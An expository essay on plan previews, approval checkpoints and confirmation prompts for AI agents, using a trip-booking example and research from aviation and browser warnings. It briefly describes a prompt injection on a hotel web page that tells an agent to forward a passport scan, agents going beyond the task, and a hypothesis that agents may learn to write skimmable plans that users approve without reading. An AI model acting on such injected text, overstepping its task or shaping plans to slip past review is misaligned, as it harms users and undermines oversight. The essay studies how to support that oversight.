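# Plan previews, approval checkpoints and confirmation prompts in AI agent interfaces

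## What plan previews, approval checkpoints and confirmation prompts are

Plan previews, approval checkpoints and confirmation prompts let a person decide what an AI agent may do before it acts. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and running a series of actions with software tools. Unlike a chatbot that can only answer with text, an agent can search a mailbox, edit files, pay for a flight or delete a database, and some of those actions are irreversible.

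A plan preview is a list of the steps an agent intends to take, shown to the user before the agent takes any of them. An approval checkpoint is a point in a task where the agent stops until a person lets it continue. A confirmation prompt is a request to allow or deny one particular action, and in coding agents it is usually called a "permission prompt". In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that four of them relied, at least some of the time, on frequent requests for the user's decision.

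### How an agent works

The language model inside an agent only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which requests one action by giving the name of a tool and its inputs, such as "search flights, Vienna to Lisbon, 11 May". Ordinary software around the model runs the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes another tool call, or a final answer if it has finished.

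The developer documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, illustrates the *agent loop* with a small example. A user asks for a fix to some failing tests. The model runs the tests, and three fail. It reads two files, edits one of them, and runs the tests again. This time they pass, the model reports the fix, and the loop ends. A bigger job can chain dozens of tool calls in the same way.

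Because the software runs the calls, it can also hold a call until the user answers. If the user denies it, the call never runs, and the model receives a rejection message instead of a result. According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. A denial therefore doesn't end the task, and the user may well be asked to approve a slightly different action a few seconds later.

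### One task with three places to step in

Suppose that Lena, who lives in Vienna, gives an agent this task: book my trip to the Lisbon conference on 12–14 May for under €900, and email the itinerary to Marta. The agent can read her calendar, search for flights and hotels, pay with her card and send email. With a plan preview, she first sees something like this:

1. Check the calendar for 11–15 May.
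2. Find a flight and a hotel within the budget.
3. Book the flight.
4. Book the hotel.
5. Email the itinerary to everyone on the conference thread.

Step 5 is wrong because she asked for an email to Marta alone. This is overreach, an action that goes beyond the task, and at this stage she can correct it by typing a few words. She can also delete steps, reorder them or add a condition, such as no departures before eight. She can't see which flight the agent will choose, what it will cost or what the email will say, because the agent hasn't looked for flights yet.

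With an approval checkpoint after step 2, the agent stops and shows her what it has found, a flight for €240 and a hotel for €390 that is 14 kilometres from the venue. A plan written before the search could not have included that distance. She can send the agent back to look for another hotel without cancelling anything, because so far it has only searched. If the checkpoint came after step 4, she would have to ask for a cancellation. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agents, calls the exchange "notification rather than control" when an agent has already done something irreversible before it asks.

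A confirmation prompt comes immediately before a single action. Lena gets one before the agent pays for the flight, another before it pays for the hotel and a third before it sends the email. The email prompt shows the full address, which belongs to the wrong Marta. The mistake wasn't visible earlier because the plan said only "Marta" and the checkpoint after the search had nothing to do with email. Lena can change little at this point. The simplest prompts offer only "allow" and "deny". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a third button for editing the details, along with a plain-language summary, a colour that marks how easily the user can undo the action, and a panel with the agent's reasons. But *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes most approval prompts in working products as a raw command on a single line, and finds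 the richer displays attached to plans and file edits.

A confirmation prompt also leaves out the rest of the task. The prompt for the hotel payment can be correct in every detail even if the flight lands a day after the booking starts.

Lena's three mistakes came to light at three different moments, which is a reason for a product to combine the designs, and some do. It is also why the phrase "human in the loop" is a poor guide to how well anyone is protected. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* makes this point, noting that a person who approves a plan has different information from a person who confirms a transaction, and that each position takes a different amount of time and work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers, who described other ways to oversee agents: setting limits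 before a run, planning jointly with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. Watching and reviewing don't make the agent wait, so Lena might spot the wrong address in a running log too late to stop the email.

### Why the next step is hard to foresee

Users need previews partly because agents don't always do the same thing with the same request, which makes their habits harder to learn. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding a free slot in a calendar or looking up the sender of an email and scheduling a meeting. Each model did each task ten times, for 1,140 runs in all.

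Yagubyan scored how alike the runs were in two ways. Tool sequence similarity compares the order of tools in two runs. It divides the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other by the length of the longer sequence, then subtracts the result from 1. If the agent makes five calls for Lena's trip on Monday and repeats all but the calendar check on Tuesday, the similarity is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8. Argument consistency is the share of inputs (dates, search terms, recipients) that two runs have in common at the same step. Tool sequence similarity averaged 0.87 and argument consistency averaged 0.69. Argument consistency fell to 0.52 for vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow".

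In these tests, a list of steps would have predicted the agent's actions fairly well, but the details shown in a confirmation prompt varied. Most of this variation was harmless, such as a reworded search query, and it did not predict failure, whereas differences in the choice of tools did. However, the test conditions made the agent easier to predict, because the tasks were short and the simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are also old by now.

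Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models, the newest from mid-2026, on web research and simulated customer service. They ran every task five times and, where a model allowed it, turned off the deliberate randomness in its word choice. Even so, the agents picked similar kinds of action from run to run but took them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways of solving a problem. There is therefore no strong reason to expect that better models will make previews unnecessary.

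The order of an agent's steps can matter a good deal. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a product return in which an agent should confirm that the item has arrived, restock it and refund the customer. The agent sometimes does all three and sometimes only pays the refund, and the damage from an interruption halfway depends on which steps came first. If Lena's agent books a non-refundable hotel and then finds that the flights have sold out, she has paid for a room she can't reach.

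The other difficulty is that later steps depend on what the agent finds. The model chooses each tool call using text that includes the results of earlier calls, so a small difference early on can change the rest of the run. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) notes that this happens even when the model's own choices involve no randomness. What the agent finds may also contain instructions, and language models do not reliably separate text they should process from instructions they should follow. Michael and Roesner count this weakness among the basic difficulties of agent permissions. For example, a hotel's web page could include a line telling the agent to forward Lena's passport scan, a step that no honest plan would have listed. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that nobody can list all the possible sequences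 of actions in advance, because developers build agents to be flexible. A plan preview is therefore a forecast, and the person who accepts it accepts some uncertainty about what the agent will do.

### Situation awareness and projection

The idea that people need to know what a machine will do next is much older than language models. It comes from research on pilots and other operators, where the standard term is situation awareness. The most widely used model of situation awareness, by the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving the current state, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next.

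In Lena's case, perception is knowing that the agent has three flights open. Comprehension is knowing that it has ruled out the cheapest because that flight lands after the opening talk. Projection is knowing that it is about to pay €240 for the second one. A log of past steps helps with perception, and an explanation of the agent's reasons helps with comprehension. A person could try to predict the next step from these, but agents vary too much from run to run to do this reliably, whereas a preview shows the next step directly.

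Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, base their design guidance on the same three levels. For the third, they recommend that a system show both its planned actions and the outcomes it predicts. If a plan lists only actions, such as "Email the itinerary", Lena has to work out for herself that the attachment will give the recipient her home address. The paper also suggests showing more information while the agent is planning or uncertain, and only short cues while it carries out the plan. It warns that showing information does not guarantee awareness, which depends on attention, timing and whatever else the person is doing.

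### When people approve without reading

That warning is the main objection to all three designs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes the approval prompt as the main point at which human judgment enters an agent's work. A prompt that nobody reads adds no human judgment. In a test described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

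Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from answering many approval requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how users repeatedly click "approve" and in time stop looking closely at what they are approving. Mitchell and colleagues point out that users are doing their own work while supervising the agent, so each request interrupts the work they care about.

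Habituation means responding less to a stimulus because it has been repeated. It overlaps with fatigue, but even a rested person can pay less attention to the two-hundredth identical confirmation box than to the first. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) looks for the effect in reviews of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a body of code. Reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests in January 2025 and 41.7% in July. Over roughly the same months, their approval rate for human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% to 29.1% in June, so they had not become more lenient in general. The figures are consistent with habituation, but they would look much the same if agents had started to write better code, which seems at least as likely a cause.

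Rubber-stamping means approving something without examining it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, cautions designers not to mistake repeated approval for growing trust, because it may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. Mitchell and colleagues expect users to keep accepting whole plans, not just small prompts, without properly reviewing them. They also offer a plausible hypothesis about how the problem could reinforce itself. If developers treat each approval as a sign of success and train agents on it, the agents may learn to write smooth plans that are easy to skim.

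Huang and Zhou (2026) describe a dilemma in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*. Users approve by reflex when there are too many prompts, but irreversible damage gets through when there are too few. Replacing three confirmation prompts with one plan preview would spare Lena two interruptions, but she would never see the wrong Marta's address.

### Two rates for judging a reviewer

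Approval records alone can't settle whether people are reading. Someone who approves nearly everything may be rubber-stamping, or may have an agent that hardly ever goes wrong. To tell these apart, researchers need proposals that they already know to be safe or unsafe, and two measures, which Hossain and colleagues use together:

- The unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful or unauthorized proposals that a reviewer approves. Lower is better.
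- The legitimate approval rate is the share of harmless, authorized proposals that a reviewer approves. Higher is better.

Take an invented test with 100 proposals, of which 10 are unsafe and 90 are harmless, and four reviewers.

| Reviewer | Unsafe approved (of 10) | Harmless approved (of 90) | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denies everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
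| Approves everything | 10 | 90 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Tosses a coin | 5 | 45 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Reads carefully | 2 | 81 | 20% | 90% | 89% |

Neither approval rate is enough on its own. A reviewer can get the best unsafe approval rate by denying everything, in which case Lena never gets to Lisbon, and the best legitimate approval rate by approving everything. The share of correct decisions is also misleading. Because most of the proposals were harmless, the reviewer who approves everything scores one point higher than the careful reader. In real use, unsafe proposals are usually much rarer than one in ten, which makes this figure even more misleading.

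The gap between the two rates is more informative. It is zero for the three reviewers who don't read and 70 points for the one who does. A new prompt design that lowers the unsafe approval rate may have helped people tell good proposals from bad ones, or it may only have made them nervous, in which case the legitimate approval rate will drop too. A needless denial blocks a legitimate action and also gives the user another prompt to answer, because the model tries another route after it gets the rejection message.

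## Pilots and vehicle operators who approve an automated plan

Airline pilots were approving automated plans long before anyone supervised a language model. A modern airliner's flight computer calculates a route and a descent, the pilot accepts them, and the autopilot flies them. In the late 1990s, human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, began to test whether pilots notice when such a plan is wrong.

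### Consent and exception

In the NASA memorandum *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, Billings (1991) distinguishes two ways of supervising an automated aircraft. Under management by consent, the machine acts only if the person agrees, while under management by exception, it acts unless the person objects. The difference matters most when the person does nothing. If an agent asks Lena to confirm before it books her flight, that is management by consent, and the flight stays unbooked if she goes to lunch without answering. If the agent instead sent her email after 30 seconds unless she clicked "stop", that would be management by exception, and the email would go out while she was at lunch as if she had approved it.

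The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation in 1978. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person. At level 4 the computer suggests one option. At level 5, which is management by consent, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, which is management by exception, it allows the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then reports to the person. The levels depend only on who makes the final decision, so a pilot who approves every plan without reading it is still working at level 5.

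Some people prefer to be asked before an automated system acts. *Teammates Instead of Tools* compared four levels of autonomy in a task where a drone helped participants identify targets. Performance, stress and workload were all better in the consent and veto modes than in the two modes that left more work to the participants. But stress was slightly higher under veto than under consent, and one participant disliked "not having any control and just reviewing".

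A veto is also hard to time, because there may be no visible reason to object early on, and by the time there is one, it may be too late to do much about it. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods studied this dilemma with working air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers, using a proposed system in which aircraft would have more freedom to choose their paths and controllers would manage only the exceptions.

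Management by consent avoids the timing problem because the automation doesn't act until the pilot approves its proposal. It still relies on the pilot to tell a good proposal from a bad one.

### What pilots missed before they consented

Aviation planners expected to move much of the talk between controllers and pilots to data link, which delivers a controller's instruction (a clearance) to the cockpit as a digital message. Cockpit software can load the message straight into the flight computer and autopilot, leaving the pilot little to do except consent.

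Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descent scenarios while responding to a series of clearances. Each scenario contained a different conflict, and the right response was to refuse the proposed action or to step in.

*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999), an earlier conference paper, defines two kinds of conflict. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong. It may break another restriction on the flight or be impossible, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is fine, but the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or does the job in an undesirable way.

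The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts and so let the automation go ahead. They missed implementation conflicts especially often, most of all when the automation did more than they expected.

*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2000) reports that in the 757 and several other Boeing aircraft, changing the landing runway in the flight computer deletes all the altitude limits stored for the descent. The designers assumed that a pilot who changes runway will want a new descent profile, since the new runway often means landing from the opposite direction. But sometimes the controller has only moved the aircraft to a parallel runway, in which case the limits still apply and the controller expects the pilot to meet them. The pilot got the runway they asked for, so they have no obvious reason to check for other changes. Similarly, if a user asked an agent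 to move a return flight by a day, the agent might also cancel the hotel because new dates usually need a new booking. The user would check the flight and could miss the cancellation.

According to Olson, pilots in highly automated cockpits no longer scan all their instruments in a regular pattern. They look at particular indications to confirm that the aircraft is doing what they expect. This is a reasonable way to check that the automation has done its job, but a poor way to notice anything else it has done. The displays didn't draw pilots' attention to errors well either. In one simulator study, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed to detect an error still missed it, which Olson blames on a cluttered layout full of numbers that looked alike. Other pilots never opened the page. The flight computer shows only a small part of its data at a time, so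 they had to know that something needed checking and remember where to find it.

Time pressure made detection significantly worse. This fits with general research on hurried decisions, which Olson summarizes as showing that people use less of the available information, give more weight to the sources they consider most important, and stick to one strategy.

Pilots who loaded clearances automatically had a weaker grasp of the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice when they were cleared to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft then began to climb, some lost time troubleshooting the autopilot because they presumed it was faulty. Entering the numbers by hand had probably made pilots look at their altitude, although nobody had designed it as a safety check. An agent that fills in a payment form for its user may remove a similar accidental check.

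Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft type were the least likely to detect inappropriate behaviour by the automated data link system. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training and didn't yet have enough experience to make up for it. In Olson's 1999 dissertation on the same problem, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, both high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation contributed to poor detection. The effect of low trust is odd, because distrustful pilots ought to look harder. Perhaps they used the automation less and knew its behaviour less well.

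Olson and Sarter also compared graphic and text displays of the clearances. The dissertation lists the type of conflict, time pressure and the two kinds of trust as contributors to missed conflicts, but not display format. A graphic display of a clearance would not show a pilot a deletion that was not in the clearance.

### Adding reasons and uncertainty to a plan

If poor feedback caused part of the pilots' trouble, better feedback should help. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Boyce and colleagues, 2014), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, sets out what an agent's display should contain, based on the three levels of situation awareness. The first level covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. The second adds its reasons, and the third adds the outcomes it predicts and how uncertain they are.

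*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the scheme with an agent that was a planning aid, not a language model. Participants played an operator directing a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, the agent recommended a Plan A and offered a Plan B as second choice, and the participant had to pick one. The right choice depended on the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities, and on incoming messages about the commander's intentions and new intelligence. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, information such as the commander's intent made Plan A the wrong choice.

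At the lowest level, participants saw only the plan. At the middle level, they also saw the agent's reasons, in a text box and in a wheel-shaped graphic with a wedge for each factor. The highest level added the agent's uncertainties, such as the effect of fog on a vehicle's speed, and made the uncertain items see-through.

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, gives the rates of correct acceptance and correct rejection for the two higher levels and the gains over the plan alone. The other figures below are calculated from these by subtraction.

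| What participants saw | Correct plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected | Wrong plans accepted | Gap between the two acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 45% | 31 points |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 33% | 54 points |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 19% | 70 points |

The first row is the most worrying for designers of plan previews, because those participants saw something close to a bare list of steps. They accepted 45% of the wrong plans. Over all eight missions they would have been right about 68% of the time, compared with 62.5% for someone who always accepted Plan A without reading it.

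The reasons helped participants judge both correct and wrong plans, while the uncertainty information helped almost entirely with wrong ones. The uncertainty information raised correct rejections by 14 points without lowering correct acceptances, so it can't simply have made participants wary of every plan. Mercado and colleagues also found that response time and workload did not rise with greater transparency.

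In other experiments in Bhaskara's review, adding more information did not always help. In one by Wright and colleagues, participants guided a convoy while an agent suggested changes of route. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area, but this benefit disappeared when the display also gave the age of the fog report. The age was relevant, but participants had to work out what it implied, and Wright and colleagues thought it had created ambiguity. In another experiment, by Selkowitz and colleagues, showing predicted outcomes helped people anticipate what would happen next, but the improvement was no longer reliable once the display also showed uncertainty.

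*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a later systematic review, covers 17 experiments. In six of them people responded to an agent's proposals, in five they supervised an agent and took over when necessary, and in six they only monitored it. The review found a promising effect of transparency on performance and situation awareness in the first two groups. One experiment similar to the vehicle study also found more correct responses to proposed plans. Only two of the 17 found an increase in mental workload, although one with unmanned vehicles found that people responded more slowly.

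### Why the pilots did worse

Display design probably explains only part of the difference between the pilots and the people who played vehicle operators. The operators saw reasons and uncertainties next to the plan, while the pilots had to search a crowded flight computer for the plan's consequences.

But the errors were also different. When Plan A was wrong, it conflicted with something in the operator's briefing or messages, and the operator could compare it with Plan B, so all the information needed for a good decision was available. The errors that pilots missed most often were side effects that appeared in neither the clearance nor the pilot's expectations, and a fuller justification of the clearance would not have revealed them. The pilots needed a list of everything that would change. They were also flying a descent, one of the busiest parts of a flight, whereas choosing between plans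 was the operators' main job.

People do stop checking a machine that is nearly always right, but the pilots met a conflict in every scenario and still missed many of them, so rarity is a weaker explanation than it seems. All of this is inferred from experiments that differ in many ways. Bhaskara noted that researchers still needed to test how time pressure or extra workload affects the benefits of transparency.

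In the vehicle experiment, the agent's recommendations were sometimes wrong, but the experimenters ensured that the supporting information was always accurate. Caution is also needed with language models because they write their reasons the same way they write their plans. If a model has misread a hotel's cancellation terms, its plan and its reasons are likely to contain the same mistake, and the reasons may make a bad plan more persuasive.

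Evidence from trained professionals is limited. Of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, 12 used people with no expertise in the job, typically students or local residents, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. The clearest exception is Skraaning and Jamieson's *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, which reports three simulator studies with licensed nuclear power plant crews. In two of them, operators could see more of what the automation of individual components was doing, and they detected more deviations and reported less workload. In the third, which is the closest to supervising a modern agent, the automation ran a start-up of the whole plant, and separate displays showed what it was doing and what it would do next. The displays brought no clear benefit when something went wrong, and operators detected fewer deviations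 and made fewer checks of their own. They may have been watching the automation instead of the plant.

Ordinary users of AI agents have one advantage over pilots in that the goals are their own. Lena knows which Marta she means, and no controller can change that by data link. In most other respects she is worse off. Nobody has taught her how the agent usually behaves or what a wrong plan looks like, and she has no second person to cross-check her. The 757 pilots had professional training and a duty to check, but they had trouble predicting what the automation would do beyond what they had asked. Someone in her first week with an agent has even less to base that prediction on.

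## Computer users who answer security warnings and permission requests

Pilots are few and highly trained, whereas the many people who answer security warnings and permission requests on phones and computers mostly have no training. Researchers have studied their responses for about two decades. In the largest study of browser warnings, users continued past 7% of one kind and 70% of another, so "nobody reads the prompts" is too simple a summary of this research. How people respond depends heavily on how often they see a prompt, how often it signals a real danger, and how it displays the facts they need.

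### Reading and understanding a permission list

Before installing an app on an early Android phone, users saw a list of everything the app could access, such as the camera or text messages. They could accept the whole list or cancel. As with a plan preview, users made one decision in advance about everything that might follow.

In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones, without revealing that the study was about security. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. In the observed installations, 4 of 24 people looked. Another ten knew about the permissions list but ignored it, and the remaining ten had never noticed it. Three of those who ignored it said they used to read it. One woman had gradually stopped worrying about apps that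 asked for her location because so many did.

Many people who read the list misunderstood it. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allowed. The large category headings caused some of the confusion. The permission to place phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money", and nearly as many people thought it let an app charge their credit card as thought it let the app make calls.

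People were also bad at working out what an app could *not* do. Of 21 participants whose chosen app had no permission to send text messages, 11 believed that it could send them. To get this right, they had to know that Android had a separate permission for texting, which the app's permission list couldn't show. Lena would have the same problem if her travel agent asked for "access to your mailbox" and she had to decide whether that included deleting messages.

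Five of the 25 people in the lab study paid attention to permissions at least some of the time and understood most of them. Felt and colleagues suggest that such users could protect others by writing bad reviews of apps that request too many permissions, since 22 of the 25 participants read reviews. This protection depends on every user getting the same app with the same permissions. Only Lena sees an agent's prompt about her hotel, and no expert will have reviewed it first.

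Prompts that look familiar are a particular hazard because users may accept them out of habit. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed each of 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of 12 versions of a consent dialog. Polite wording, and button labels that stressed the choice was voluntary, made people less likely to consent, although research in social psychology would predict the opposite. Böhme and Köpsell argue that years of software licence agreements have taught people to accept anything that resembles one. Indifference to privacy is unlikely to be the reason, since these users had sought out a privacy tool.

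*(Un)informed Consent* (2019) reports field experiments with 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site. Visitors responded differently to a cookie notice depending on where it appeared and which choices it offered.

### Twenty-five million browser warnings

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) provides the best evidence that people do heed some warnings. It used anonymous usage data from Chrome and Firefox to examine how people responded to 25.4 million warnings in the spring and early summer of 2013. All the warnings filled the page and let the user continue anyway. Malware warnings concerned sites that might infect the computer, and phishing warnings concerned sites that imitate others to steal passwords. SSL warnings appeared when the browser couldn't confirm a site's identity from its certificate.

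| Warning | Continued anyway, Firefox | Continued anyway, Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, so these percentages approximate the rate of unsafe approvals. Users turned back 77% to 93% of the time. SSL warnings are different because a badly configured but harmless website can trigger them, and users often had good reason to continue. The 70.2% therefore includes both careless and sensible decisions, and the data can't be used to tell them apart.

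These results look far better than those of Anthropic's paid testers, who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, but I would not conclude that browser users are more careful people.

A browser shows a malware warning only after an automated check has found something suspicious, so the warning is itself evidence of danger. But a confirmation prompt typically appears before every action of a certain kind, harmless or not, and the user has to find any problem unaided.

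Akhawe and Felt considered why Chrome users clicked through SSL warnings twice as often as Firefox users. The number of clicks required probably wasn't the cause, although Firefox required three and Chrome only one. For malware and phishing warnings, Chrome required more clicks than Firefox, and its users still continued more often. Of the Firefox users who made the first two clicks on an SSL warning, 84% went on to make the third. People seem to decide once whether to continue, then make as many clicks as the warning requires.

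A more promising explanation is that Firefox saved a user's decision about a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Suppose someone turns back from one site and visits another nine times. Firefox would record two warnings and one click-through, or 50%. Chrome would record ten warnings and nine click-throughs, or 90%, for the same behaviour. The repeated warnings may also have made Chrome users pay less attention. Differences in the browsers' designs and the sites they covered probably explain some of the gap too.

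There were other signs of fatigue. Chrome's most common SSL error made up 56% of its SSL warnings, and users continued past it 82% of the time. Expired certificates made up 18% of the warnings, and users continued past those 57% of the time. About half of the decisions on the common error took under 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. In Firefox, which didn't show the type of error on the main warning, the type made little difference to what users did. Users clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button on only 1.6% of SSL warnings, so if a confirmation prompt puts an email's recipient behind a "details" link, few users are likely to see it.

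Technical skill did not reliably make users more likely to heed warnings. Linux users continued past 35% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 9% for Windows users, although Linux offers no special protection against phishing. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled users may be more confident or more curious. That is a little worrying for coding agents, whose users are mostly programmers.

Earlier laboratory studies found much higher click-through rates, often between 55% and 100%. Some tested older and weaker warnings. But in one of the studies, more than 40% of participants said being in a laboratory influenced them to continue, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Experiments on agent prompts could exaggerate people's carelessness for the same reason.

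### How fast attention falls

Click-through rates can't show whether people have stopped looking at warnings or have looked and decided to continue. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) measured attention directly. They scanned the brains of 15 people and tracked their eye movements for half an hour a day on five consecutive days, while the participants looked at pictures of security warnings and ordinary software. Half of the warnings looked the same every time, while the rest changed between showings, with a red background, an added symbol, a jiggle or a zoom.

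The theory behind the experiment is that the brain stores a model of what it has seen and responds less to anything that matches. Activity in visual areas fell with repetition, and so did the number of times participants' eyes settled on different parts of a warning. That number averaged 9.1 on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. It fell by about 0.25 with each repetition within a day and rose by about 0.4 overnight. Participants saw each warning four times a day, so the number fell more during the day than it recovered overnight. Attention fell more slowly for the warnings that changed, but it did not recover any better between days.

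Someone who knows a warning well needs less time to read it, so looking less isn't necessarily a mistake. The second experiment tested whether behaviour got worse too. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three apps each weekday from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, they saw a list of permissions. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions that they must refuse, such as permission to delete their photos or sell their browsing data, and they could lose course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps. They saw fewer than five lists a day on average.

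At the start, students refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who saw a list with a fixed design refused 55%, and those who saw a list with a changing design refused 76%.

Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, and some may have concluded that the danger wasn't real, which would be learning rather than habituation. But this was true of both groups, so it can't easily explain the 21-point difference between them. The refusal figures cover only risky apps and don't show whether the changing design also put people off harmless ones.

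The decline is striking because the conditions were favourable. The students knew exactly what to look for, about a third of the lists contained it, and they saw only a handful of lists each day, whereas a coding agent can produce that many permission prompts in a few minutes.

Habituation also spreads from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* reports two field experiments and a brain-scanning experiment in which people who had grown used to ordinary notifications paid less attention to security warnings. Giving the warnings a different look, or requiring a different action to answer them, reduced the effect. A bank transfer prompt that looks like a software update notice may therefore get little attention even the first time it appears.

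### When real danger is rare

People can miss a problem even when they are trying hard to find it. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping, see-through objects, roughly as an airport screener looks for weapons in an X-ray image. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

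People who rarely find what they are looking for learn to stop searching sooner, which is called the low-prevalence effect. When tools were rarest, volunteers gave up on an image in less time than they typically needed to find a tool. Changing the look of a prompt helps against habituation, but it wouldn't obviously help here, because the images were already all different.

If the same percentages applied to 1,000 proposed actions, a reviewer would miss 35 unsafe actions if 500 were unsafe, 16 if 100 were unsafe and 3 if 10 were unsafe. Fewer unsafe actions would get through with a safer agent, but the reviewer would catch a smaller share of them. Human approval is therefore least reliable at catching unsafe actions when the agent is nearly always right.

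Reading a prompt differs from searching an image, so the exact percentages are unlikely to be the same. The prompt most like an image search is probably a long command or a list of changes with one wrong item. Still, reviewers are likely to perform better in experiments with many unsafe proposals than in ordinary use. In the vehicle experiment by Mercado and colleagues, three in eight of the recommended plans were wrong, and few people would keep using an agent that was wrong that often.

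### Making people look at the important line

In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested ways to draw people's attention to the one field in a dialog that should decide their answer. They recruited online workers to review games. The third game's website, which the researchers secretly ran, appeared to need a Microsoft plugin and showed a realistic installation dialog. The dialog listed the publisher as "Microsoft Corporation" for some participants and as "Miicr0s0ft Corporation", spelled with two zeros, for others.

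Most of the designs blocked the "install" button until the user had waited or done something:

- An animation moved a yellow highlight from the button to the publisher's name.
- The publisher's name disappeared and returned letter by letter over four seconds.
- The user had to swipe the mouse across the name.
- The user had to retype the name, with pasting disabled.
- A small pop-up asked the user to look at the name and click OK.

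The delay began only when the user moved the mouse towards "install", so anyone who wanted to refuse could do so at once. The researchers' preferred designs cut the share of people who chose the less safe option by up to half. A second experiment, in which a game asked for access to all files and folders, produced effects of similar size, though with fewer participants.

In a third experiment, participants repeatedly answered the same dialog while its highlighted field contained nothing useful, and then the field changed to show information they needed. People who saw the blocking designs were two to three times as likely to notice the change the first time it appeared. But Vance and colleagues' review of earlier research reports that only 14% of users in this experiment noticed it immediately. If that was the rate for an ordinary dialog, even tripling it would leave more than half of people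 unaware. In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), the team that ran this experiment compared four rates of exposure and found that showing a dialog more often could cut to a third the share of people who noticed a change.

These designs suit occasional decisions better than routine ones. Refusing a browser plugin of doubtful origin is the safe choice and takes no time. With an agent, the user normally wants to approve, so a four-second delay before each of 50 approvals would waste more than three minutes on actions that were almost all fine. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues expected retyping to be "quite annoying" but thought it might be appropriate where a mistake would be especially serious. Lena could reasonably retype the amount of a €5,000 transfer, but nobody would tolerate retyping something for every search.

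### Undo instead of "are you sure?"

Interface designers have long argued that, for most mistakes, letting people undo an action is better than asking them to confirm it. In *Design Rules Based on Analyses of Human Error* (1983), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman imagines a user who tells a computer to delete an important file, confirms the request more than once, and realizes the mistake just after the file is gone. The confirmations fail because the user is still sure they want to delete something and doesn't reconsider which file they named.

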